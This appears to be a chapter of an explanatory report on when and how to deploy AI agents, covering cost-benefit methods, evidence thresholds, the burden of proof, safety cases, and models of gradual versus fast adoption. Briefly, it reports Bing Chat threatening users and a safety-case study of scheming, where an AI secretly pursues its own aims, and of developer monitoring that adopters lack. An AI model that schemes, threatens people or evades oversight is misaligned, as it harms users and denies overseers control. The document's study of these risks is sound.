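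READY takes the reliability target as given, but choosing the target is a cost-benefit decision. When Claude Sonnet 5 handled cases and people reviewed 29.6% of them, the combined system got about 86% right. Suppose people working alone would get 90% right at $5.00 a case, and the agent costs $0.50 a case to run. The combined system then saves about $302 per 100 cases but makes 4.4 more errors, so it is worthwhile if an error costs less than about $69. Errors about refunds may cost less than that, but errors about kidney injuries are unlikely to.

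The method can also include a limit on severe losses, though the hospital study didn't use one. With 375 test cases, the worst 1% is about four cases, far too few to estimate rare, severe losses.

### Whose costs count

The costs and benefits of an agent are different for a retailer than for a whole country. *The Green Book 2026* requires public bodies to consider effects on UK society as a whole, including households, businesses and charities, as well as on their own budgets. It treats a payment made without any good or service in return as a transfer, which makes one party richer and another poorer by the same amount.

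| Item | In the retailer's accounts | For society |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of a clerk's time saved | The wage | The value of what the clerk does instead |
| A fine for leaking data | A cost | No net cost, because the government receives the money |
| Harm to people whose data leaked | Only the compensation paid | The full harm |
| An hour a customer spends chasing a refund | Nothing, unless the customer stops buying | The value of the hour |
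| A refund wrongly refused and never challenged | A saving | No net change, but the customer is poorer |

An agent can be good for the firm and bad for society. Suppose it causes one customer in ten to spend an extra hour chasing a refund, and an hour is worth $20. Customers then lose $200,000 a year, which exceeds the retailer's first-year gain of $160,000 and leaves society $40,000 worse off. If the agent instead saved every customer ten minutes, customers would gain about $333,000, and a retailer that looked only at its own accounts might reject an agent that was good for the public.

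Firms should count their own costs in full and separately list the effects on outsiders, including those the firms don't have to pay for. Developers are better placed to estimate severe-failure rates because they can combine records from many customers. Governments have to add the effects that no single firm sees, such as many agents failing together. But a national assessment may exclude people abroad. *The Green Book 2026* normally counts only UK residents, so a British assessment that follows it would leave out damage like that from OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal.

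*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that choose how much AI to install and how much to spend on verifying its work. In the model, moving a little of firms' spending from AI capacity to verification makes society better off, even when extra verification alone wouldn't. This is a theorem about simplified firms, so it can't show how much spending real firms should shift. But it suggests that a regulator should look at how widely firms use agents as well as how carefully they check them.

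### How the Magenta Book guidance would measure the inputs

An assessment made before deployment relies on forecasts, which evaluators have to check against results. The UK government's main guide to this kind of evaluation is the Magenta Book. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, applies it to AI in central government and public services.

The guidance recommends that evaluators start with a theory of change, an account of how the system should produce its benefits, what has to be true for that to happen, and what harm it might do. For the refund agent, this would include the possibility that clerks stop reading the cases they approve. Evaluators should also record a baseline before the roll-out, because h and e₀ describe the refund desk without the agent and are hard to measure once the clerks have gone.

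Evaluators should consider a randomised trial first and rule it out only if infeasible or inappropriate. They can randomise who gets the system, when they get it, or who receives encouragement and training to use it. If none of these works, they can use statistical methods to construct a comparison group, or gather evidence on whether each step in the theory of change happened. Whatever the method, the report should describe exactly what the comparison group was doing.

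The guidance also recommends repeating evaluations as the system changes and naming the AI model used. It recommends samples large enough to show effects on particular groups, which may mean deliberately including more people from small groups.

One of its hypothetical cases shows how easily an assessment can miss a cost. Grant officers using an AI system that flags suspected fraud reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, while officers without it reject 5% of a similar number. Appeals overturn the same share of rejections in both groups. The guidance concludes that the AI system didn't lead officers to reject more legitimate applications, but that doesn't follow. Officers rejected about 2,000 applications with the system and 1,000 without it, so the same share means about twice as many successful appeals. If appeals overturned 4% of rejections, officers would have wrongly rejected about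 80 applicants with the system and 40 without it, not counting anyone who never appealed.

The system may still be worth having, because on those figures it also led to 960 more correct rejections. A cost-benefit assessment would weigh the money saved by those rejections against the harm to the 40 additional people.

### Harms without a price, hidden losers and falling prices

Some critics object that money is the wrong measure for certain harms. Nobody can give a convincing price for a false accusation of fraud, yet leaving it out of the assessment in effect values it at zero. *The Green Book 2026* accepts that some effects have no reliable price. It recommends counting such effects where possible, describing them otherwise, and never relying on a benefit-cost ratio alone.

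A switching value can help here too. If the refund agent would falsely accuse 50 customers a year, each accusation would have to do $3,200 of harm to cancel the first-year benefit. A manager can say whether the harm is clearly greater or smaller than that without knowing its exact price. This method requires an estimate of the number of accusations. It is also unsuitable for harms that a firm shouldn't trade for money at any price. For those, it is better to bar the agent from the action and then compare the costs of the remaining options.

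The second objection is that a positive total can hide people who lose. A positive total means that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but the calculation doesn't require them to. Analysts usually respond by reporting results for each group and, if the effects are large, giving more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. *The Green Book 2026* calculates a group's weight by dividing the national median income by the group's median income and raising the result to the power of 1.3. A group with half the national median income has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.5.

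Suppose the refund agent makes the retailer $160,000 better off and its customers $100,000 worse off. The unweighted total is a gain of $60,000. If the customers all belong to a group with half the median income, and their losses have a weight of about 2.46 while the retailer's gain has a weight of 1, the total becomes a loss of about $86,000. Analysts must show both totals because the choice of weight is partly a moral judgement. Neither total shows whether 10,000 customers lost $10 each or ten customers lost $10,000 each, so the assessment should also report the largest individual losses.

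The third objection is that AI prices fall so fast that any assessment is soon out of date. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling about five- to tenfold a year, and Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the annual fall was about 13-fold. But running the agent accounts for only $0.50 of the retailer's $2.30 cost per case. A tenfold price cut would raise the first-year benefit from $160,000 to $205,000. Because the cost of a leaked database would stay the same, the break-even rate would change only from 1 in 1.25 million to about 1 in 980,000.

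*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification depends on scarce experts and slow feedback. It predicts that firms will respond by deploying agents without checking them. The retailer would be tempted to do this, because dropping the $1.00 check would save more than twice as much as the tenfold price cut. The prediction could be wrong if AI systems become good enough to do most of the checking, but the retailer would then need evidence about the checker's errors as well as the agent's.

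The assessment therefore remains useful when prices fall, as long as the retailer updates the running cost often. Changes in the agents themselves are a bigger problem, because when a developer replaces the model, the retailer can look up the new price in a minute but has to measure the error rate and the checking time again.

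## How strong should the evidence be, and who must supply it?

Deploying an AI agent should require stronger evidence when a bad agent would do more damage. A short calculation gives the required level of confidence. Deciding who should supply the evidence is harder, because the developer knows the most about the agent but also profits from selling it.

### The decision threshold

Suppose an agent is either good or bad and a firm can't be sure which. Compared with not deploying it, a good agent brings a benefit B and a bad one a loss L. If p is the probability that the agent is good, the expected gain from deploying it is

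pB − (1 − p)L

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(B + L) > L, so the firm should deploy when

p > L/(B + L)

The threshold is 50% when the benefit and the loss are equal, and 90% when the loss is nine times the benefit.

The retailer's refund agent saves $160,000 in its first year if it never fails severely. Suppose a bad agent would leak the customer database once that year, at a cost of $2 million. The retailer would then be $1.84 million worse off overall, so it should be at least 92% confident that the agent won't fail severely before deploying it. If limits on the agent's permissions capped the cost of each severe failure at $20,000, and a bad agent would have ten of them that year, the overall loss would be $40,000 and the threshold would fall to 20%.

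Any single standard for all uses will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Suppose a rule requires 90% confidence that an agent is good before a firm can deploy it. An agent that sorts internal email might gain the firm $90,000 if it is good and cost it $10,000 if it is bad. At 60% confidence, the expected gain is $50,000, but the rule forbids the agent. Another agent might gain the firm $10,000 if it is good and cost it $990,000 if it is bad. At 95% confidence, the rule allows this agent, although the firm should expect to lose $40,000.

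The formula treats deployment as a one-time choice, but a firm that waits or starts small may learn more before it commits. Deploying a real agent can also have more than two outcomes, which a firm can handle by weighting each gain or loss by its probability. The firm also needs a way to estimate p, which is a bigger difficulty.

### Getting from test results to confidence

Odds, which are p divided by 1 − p, make it easier to see how evidence changes p. The firm should deploy when the odds that the agent is good exceed L/B. A test result multiplies these odds by the chance that a good agent would produce it, divided by the chance that a bad agent would.

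Suppose 90% of good agents pass a certain test, and so do 30% of bad ones. A pass then triples the odds that an agent is good. A firm that starts at 50% confidence moves to 75% after one pass and to 90% after a pass on a second, independent test. If 60% of bad agents pass, each pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the firm needs six independent passes to reach 90%. The value of a test depends heavily on how often bad agents pass it, which developers rarely report.

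The amount of evidence needed also depends on how confident someone is before testing. A sceptic who starts at 20% confidence needs four passes on the better test, while the first firm needed two. So two people can agree about every test result and still reasonably disagree about whether to deploy.

### The standard for approving drugs

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or by rejecting one that does. Under the usual standard of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the false-positive rate that would minimise expected harm to patients. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this measure, the FDA's standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat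 too lax for prostate cancer.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) uses an earlier version of the method, which scores harm from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects, which are scored at 0.07 per patient for every drug. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, so that error is scored by the disease's severity. The model also counts harm to people in the trial and to everyone else who must wait for the result. It assumes that half of the drugs tested work, then finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

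The third column below applies L/(B + L) to these scores, with side effects as L and the severity of the disease as B.

| Disease | Severity | Confidence needed to approve | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 21% | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 41% | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

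The 27.9% in the last column is the chance that an ineffective drug would pass, not the chance that an approved drug is ineffective. Since almost 99% of effective drugs would also pass, about 22% of the approved drugs for pancreatic cancer wouldn't work. That would be too high a share for headache pills, but people with pancreatic cancer lose far more by missing a drug that works than by trying one that doesn't.

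The 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 version and too lax for the other five. Deadlier diseases also tend to need smaller trials, because delay does more harm. The best trial size is 1,027 patients per group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer. All these figures depend on the assumptions, and the standard should be stricter if a smaller share of drugs work or if side effects are worse.

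The FDA has since moved towards methods that estimate p directly. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains that Bayesian methods combine a trial's data with earlier evidence to give the chance that a treatment works. The FDA published guidance on these methods for medical devices in 2010 and now has draft guidance for drugs. But a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), points out that the first approach the draft proposes for designing a trial is still calibrated to the false-positive rate.

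### Where the comparison with agents fails

Drug approval supports matching the standard of evidence to the stakes, but its numbers don't apply to agents. Montazerhodjat and Lo could take their scores from national health statistics. Nobody has similar statistics for agents' mistakes, and the cost of those mistakes varies from firm to firm.

In the drug model, total harm rises in proportion to the number of patients, and the worst case is a useless drug with ordinary side effects. An AI agent can do most of its damage in one rare failure, and a shared fault can hit a thousand firms on the same day. A model that omits severe failures would set the evidence threshold for such an agent much too low.

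Drugs and agents also differ in whom they affect. A patient who takes a new drug gets the possible benefit and the side effects, and can refuse it. The retailer gets most of the savings from its agent, while the customers who lose money to its mistakes may not know they are dealing with one. Delay usually does less harm with agents, since a retailer that waits six months still has its clerks, but that wouldn't be true of an agent that could relieve an understaffed hospital.

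Agents are easier to approve than drugs in one respect: a firm can often limit what an agent can access, which reduces the harm it could do and so lowers the threshold of evidence needed. A drug company can't limit how much harm its drug will do inside a patient, so a regulator can mostly only wait for better evidence. But a firm may have to meet even the lower threshold repeatedly, because a developer may replace an agent's model a month later, whereas an approved drug stays the same chemical.

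### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same calculation when they decide whether to regulate, because a rule is useful if the danger is real and a burden if it isn't. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, and asked for rules based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood the extra risk of AI compared with existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors made a narrower demand, for strong evidence of risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policies.

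Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all three and reply that demanding too much evidence before regulating favours inaction. They argue that the available evidence is biased, so a lack of evidence of harm is a poor sign of safety. Companies choose what to publish, researchers study what is easy to measure, and the industry funds much of the research. When Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

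Casper and colleagues also point to earlier industries that used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action.

The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco case shows that an industry can dispute strong evidence, not that governments should act on weak evidence. Climate change is a closer match, because most of the damage still lay ahead in 1990. In both cases, the warnings turned out to be right. A fair test would also include warnings that turned out to be wrong, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* doesn't include one.

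The best argument in Casper and colleagues' paper doesn't depend on history. It separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning an agent from hospitals is substantive regulation, while requiring its developer to report accidents is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. The decision threshold leads to the same conclusion. If an unnecessary ban would cost society as much as a necessary one would save, a government should be at least 50% confident that the danger is real before imposing it. The threshold falls to about 2% for a reporting duty if an unnecessary one would cost a fiftieth of what a necessary one would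 save.

They propose 15 goals of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, monitor systems after release and report serious incidents. Other goals would protect whistleblowers and let courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors'. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the UK and the United States had adopted one each.

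Critics might call the 15 goals burdensome, or a first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this, and that heavier rules would follow only if the new information persuaded people. The first answer is convincing for OpenAI or Google, but less so for a small company that would have to hire someone to write the documents.

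The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani's group has since acknowledged the tobacco and fossil-fuel precedents and recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm after deployment and protect outside researchers. Casper and colleagues had criticised the group's original article because five of its 17 authors had company ties that it didn't list, but the later statement lists its authors' interests. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what an agent may do.

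### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which Bommasani and Casper helped to write, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report, produced with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, makes no policy recommendations.

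*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the idea of such a dilemma. Its author argues that stories and improvised forecasting models are not evidence, that keeping the status quo is often best, and that drastic action on AI needs much stronger support. A commenter replied that doing nothing is also a decision and deserves no special protection. The author answered that the real alternative to spending money on AI risk is spending it on something with proven benefits.

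The commenter is right that the calculation should treat inaction like any other option, since acting and not acting both have expected costs. But the author is right that the cost of acting includes the benefits of other ways the money could have been spent. Neither point establishes whether p is above the threshold for a particular rule.

Early rules can go wrong. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers, which may make such rules less effective. How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. A threshold for registration will cause some unnecessary paperwork and miss some models, while a threshold for banning models could do much more damage.

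Part of the dilemma also comes from secrecy. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but often don't disclose this. Governments can require them to disclose such results without waiting for new science. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, asks policymakers for more transparency and reporting from leading developers.

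Companies that ask for evidence-based rules don't always supply much evidence themselves. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments to US agencies about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. This is some evidence against the fear that companies swamp regulators with technical material, at least through public comments. But counting citations doesn't measure whether they support the argument, and companies have other ways to influence regulators.

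### Who carries the burden of proof

When evidence is thin, the burden of proof determines the default decision. Suppose developers offer 100 agents, of which 20 are bad, and nobody can tell which. Each good agent would bring a benefit of $10,000 and each bad one a loss of $90,000. If opponents have to prove harm, firms deploy all 100, for a net loss of $1 million. If supporters have to prove safety, firms deploy none and lose nothing. But if a bad agent costs only $10,000, deploying all 100 brings a net gain of $600,000, which firms would miss if supporters bore the burden. So supporters should bear the burden when the share of good agents is below L/(B + L), where B is the benefit from a good agent and L is the loss from a bad one. Otherwise, opponents should bear it. It also makes sense to favour placing the burden on whoever can produce the evidence most cheaply.

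The developer can often supply the evidence, at least for the model itself. It can test once on behalf of thousands of customers and look at records that nobody else can see. But it will need to state which uses its evidence covers, and small developers may be unable to afford the tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill that would put the burden on developers by requiring approval before an advanced model is released.

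An adopter knows its own customers and can try the agent on its own cases. But if adopters alone must supply the evidence, a thousand retailers will have to repeat similar tests without access to the developer's records. Most will be too small to detect a rare failure, and many will trust the seller instead of testing.

If the regulator carries the burden of proof, it has to show that an agent is dangerous before restricting its use. This protects useful agents from vague fears, but the regulator depends on information from companies that gain by withholding it. By the time the regulator has enough evidence, firms may have dismissed the staff who used to do the agent's work. The power to block dangerous models is therefore much more useful if the regulator can also demand test results.

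The burden of proof can be split. The developer could supply evidence about the model's known failures and the adopter about its own limits and checks, while the regulator looks for harm that spans multiple firms. The split works only if their evidence fits together, and safety cases are the main method for combining it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an organised argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have used them since, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies.

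A safety case for the refund agent might start with the claim that it is acceptably safe to pay small refunds at this retailer, then break that claim into parts. The agent can't pay more than the limit, because the payment system blocks it. It can't leak the database, because it can open only one record at a time. Clerks will notice a run of wrong refunds within a day. Each part needs its own evidence, such as tests of the payment system or a trial in which someone plants wrong refunds and counts how many the clerks find. If the clerks find half, a reader can tell which claim has failed, which they couldn't tell from a benchmark score of 92%.

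Safety cases can still turn into what safety engineers call paper safety, where people write the document to justify a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI are at risk of this because people mostly start them once the model exists. In aviation, the argument starts with the design, and engineers base their judgment that an aircraft is safe on choices made throughout its development as well as on tests without crashes. One published example of an AI safety case uses only test evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and it doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

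In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to build a case from the adopter's side. They imagined a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. They considered the danger of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. They hoped to reuse a safety argument published by Google DeepMind, but had to drop the part about oversight because a customer doesn't acquire the developer's monitoring along with the model. Switching off the agent also wouldn't remove bad code from robots already sold.

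They conclude that adopters need a safety case for the model itself, which they can build into their own safety case, and that developers don't currently provide one. They also worry that AI tools can now write a convincing safety case that nobody at the company understands. They propose requiring the person who approves the deployment to explain the argument, predict how the system will behave, challenge the weak points and list what they don't understand. They have designed tests for this but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

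### When the seller supplies the evidence

Even an honest developer may set too low a threshold. Suppose a good agent would bring $10 million in benefits, all to the developer, and a bad one would do $90 million of damage, of which the developer would bear $10 million. The developer would expect to gain from deploying any agent that is more than 50% likely to be good, but that probability must exceed 90% before the expected benefits outweigh the expected damage to everyone. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no established way to check a developer's decision about acceptable risk before release.

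Selective reporting makes this worse. If a bad agent has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck and the seller runs 20 independent tests, the agent has a 64% chance of passing at least one. A buyer who sees only that pass will mistake it for strong evidence. Companies also have a legal reason not to look for problems. Casper and colleagues quote advice that warns firms against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They therefore want courts to compare developers' records, so that sparse records would count against a company.

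Drug companies also pay for the trials of their own products, so a seller can produce usable evidence under the right conditions. The FDA can examine a trial's plan beforehand and its data afterwards, and can refuse approval. The retailer has no such power, but it can ask an agent's seller to name the tests in advance, report every result and let an outside tester publish without the seller's permission. It can also run its own private test on old refund requests. If the seller refuses all three requests, the retailer should treat a good score from that seller as only slightly better than no score.

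## Is it better to wait for evidence or to deploy and learn?

An evidence-first rollout widens an agent's use only after specified evidence of benefit and safety exists. Fast deployment widens use quickly and corrects problems as they appear. Economists have modelled the choice, and which policy is better depends mainly on whether the harm can be undone and whether it can be discovered without using the agent widely.

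### The case for waiting

Waiting keeps more options open. A retailer can still deploy its refund agent after a six-month delay, but if it deploys too early, the agent may leak the customer database, which can't be undone. In the worked example, the agent saved $310,000 a year before set-up costs, so a six-month delay costs $155,000. A leak costs $2 million, so the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of a leak by more than about eight percentage points.

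Firms that bear only part of the harm will also tend to deploy too early, and their mistakes are harder to correct when they depend on the agent. A firm that plans to fix problems as they appear is assuming it can still manage without the agent, which may not be true once the clerks who did the work have left.

### The case for speed

Each day of delay also costs the retailer about $850, and may cost a hospital without enough staff much more. The people harmed by delay are hard to identify, because a patient who would have been treated sooner with an agent will probably never know it. Patients harmed by an agent can complain, so regulators and managers hear more about the harm from deploying agents than about the harm from waiting.

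Some problems appear only once an agent is in use. A benchmark with simulated customers would probably have missed the trouble with frustrated customers in Alibaba's trial, because part of the problem was how the human workers responded.

People and institutions also adapt to a technology by using it. Clerks learn which requests to take back from the agent, and regulators learn which records to ask for. It is hard to write good procedures for work nobody has done yet. Waiting can also go on indefinitely, because developers replace their models every few months, and a firm that insists on complete evidence about one agent may not have it until the developer is withdrawing that agent.

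### The cost of delaying driverless cars

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, is the classic estimate of the harm delay can cause. It compares allowing driverless cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Kalra and Groves simulated 500 possible futures, which differed in such things as how fast the cars improved and how quickly people bought them.

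RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 futures. It came close only when the cars improved quickly without being widely used, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

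These results depend heavily on the assumption that the cars are already safer than the average driver when they go on sale. The study therefore measures the harm from waiting for near-perfect cars when the available ones are known to be better than the alternative. A firm considering a new agent usually doesn't know whether the agent is better than the alternative. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to show that a car had reached a given level of safety before people used it widely.

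Kalra also warned that a backlash to a single crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She concluded that the right moment to deploy is "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

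### Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for gradual adoption

The main economic model in favour of going slowly is in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024). In the model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster happens at a random time and damages every sector that uses the technology, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The paper's example is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

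In this model, nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. People learn as time passes, whether or not any sector uses the technology.

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds its expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. That loss is the chance that the disaster arrives now, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the present value of everything it would then lose. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, and the others should follow as the risk falls. Adoption should therefore be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up later.

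In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology could not stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 4% a year. The table applies their formula to two versions of the new technology, one improving by 2.6% a year and the other by 3.8%.

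| Years since the start | Remaining chance of a disaster | Best share of sectors using it (2.6%) | Best share of sectors using it (3.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Society should start adopting the faster-improving technology slightly earlier but then adopt it more slowly, because the damage is proportional to the technology's power and so grows with it. Suppose a trapped sector has a net loss of $1 in the first year. If the loss grows by 2.6% a year, its present value at a 4% discount rate is about $71, which is 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026). If it grows by 3.8% a year, the present value is $500. The benefits also grow faster, but most of them lie so far in the future that a few years' delay loses only a small share of them.

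The result holds only if the damage in a sector would exceed everything the technology produces there. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt faster. So the result may apply to an agent that could disable a country's banks, but doesn't apply to one that sometimes refunds the wrong amount.

The figure of 40 to 60 years is also an illustration, not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by taking the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubling it to cover lesser disasters. Nobody has measured the other inputs for AI either.

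Their model also supports the complaint that firms ignore harm to others. A firm that would bear only part of the damage adopts the technology too early, and the wrong sectors may adopt it first. For instance, AI-generated disinformation might be profitable for social media companies but terrible for democracy. Possible remedies include a tax on using the technology, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

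### Gans's argument for learning through use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected to the assumption that people learn about harm just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that they discover it only through use. His model has two periods and four main quantities:

- b is the benefit from each unit of adoption in each period.
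- d is the damage from each unit if the AI is harmful. It is larger than b, so nobody would knowingly use harmful AI.
- μ (mu) is the probability, before anyone has used the AI, that it is harmful.
- δ (delta) is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit in the second period.

Let x be the share of possible users who adopt in the first period. If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in that period is also x. With 30% adoption, the chance is 30%.

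Suppose b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. If nobody could learn anything, each unit of adoption would bring b − μd on average, which is positive when μ is below b/d, or 0.25.

Now suppose people can learn and can also stop using the AI. Full adoption brings b − μd in the first period and reveals for certain whether the AI is harmful. If it is harmless, which has probability 1 − μ, everyone continues and gains b again. If it is harmful, everyone stops. The total expected value is

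b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/4.9 ≈ 0.39

At μ = 0.30, for example, full adoption loses 0.20 on average in the first period but gains 0.63 in the second, so it is worthwhile. Below the cutoff, full adoption is also better than starting with any level of partial adoption. The calculation gives a plus sign in the cutoff's denominator, but the posted manuscript prints a minus sign, which would raise the cutoff to 0.61.

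If adoption is irreversible, the first-period users are stuck. The others can still stay out if someone discovers harm, and otherwise they all adopt in the second period. The expected value is then

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμx(1 − x)(d − b)

The first part is what society would get without learning, if a share x adopted now and everyone else later. The second part is the value of learning. There is a probability μx that someone discovers harm, which spares the remaining 1 − x users a net loss of d − b each. Early adoption makes discovery more likely but leaves fewer people who can benefit from it. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best starting share:

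x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

At μ = 0.20, the best adoption share is 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 69%. Full adoption is best only when μ is below b/((1 + δ)d − δb), which is about 0.15. Above that threshold, the best share falls as μ rises, reaching about 41% at μ = 0.286. Beyond 0.286, it drops straight to zero because the value of learning no longer justifies the expected damage.

| Probability of harm (μ) | Best first-period adoption without learning | With learning, reversible | With learning, irreversible |
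|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 0.27 | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimist more cautious and a moderate pessimist bolder. Being able to stop is also valuable in itself. At μ = 0.20, the best plan is worth 0.92 if adoption is reversible but only 0.43 if it isn't.

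The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman arises from different assumptions about where learning happens. In a version where μ is still 0.20 and adoption is still irreversible, a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding any harm during the first period, and nobody learns anything from use. Each unit of early adoption still gains 0.20 in the first period. But there is now a 10% chance that the laboratory finds harm too late for that adopter, with a discounted loss of 2.7, or 0.27 on average. The best starting share is therefore zero instead of 69%, although the stakes and the probability of harm are the same.

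Gans thinks laboratory learning suits products such as drugs and building materials, which behave in tests much as they do in the world. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A chatbot might discourage students by making assessment harder, or help them later by providing personal tuition, and a short test would not reliably show either effect. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his study, points out that the case for a pause depends on learning something during it. A retailer that waits six months without running any tests just loses $155,000.

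Gans models a single decision-maker but notes that a country could instead learn from other countries' policies. Retailers can likewise learn from one another's deployments, but each would prefer the others to go first and make the mistakes, so they may all wait and learn too little.

Gans's published version (2025) keeps the general conclusion that learning through use favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. But in a commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he called for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of a pause in AI development. This is much more cautious than full adoption, and his model does not address whether people can learn enough from small experiments.

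### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI uses an approach it calls iterative deployment. It releases an AI system, watches how people use it, and applies what it learns to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this approach on the belief that AI will advance through many increasingly useful systems rather than in one sudden jump. If so, experience with each system helps prepare for the next, and regular releases give society time to adapt.

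However, OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it may limit riskier models to trusted users or controlled settings. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued more strongly for deployment, saying that the only appropriate way to address the risks is to "ship product and learn".

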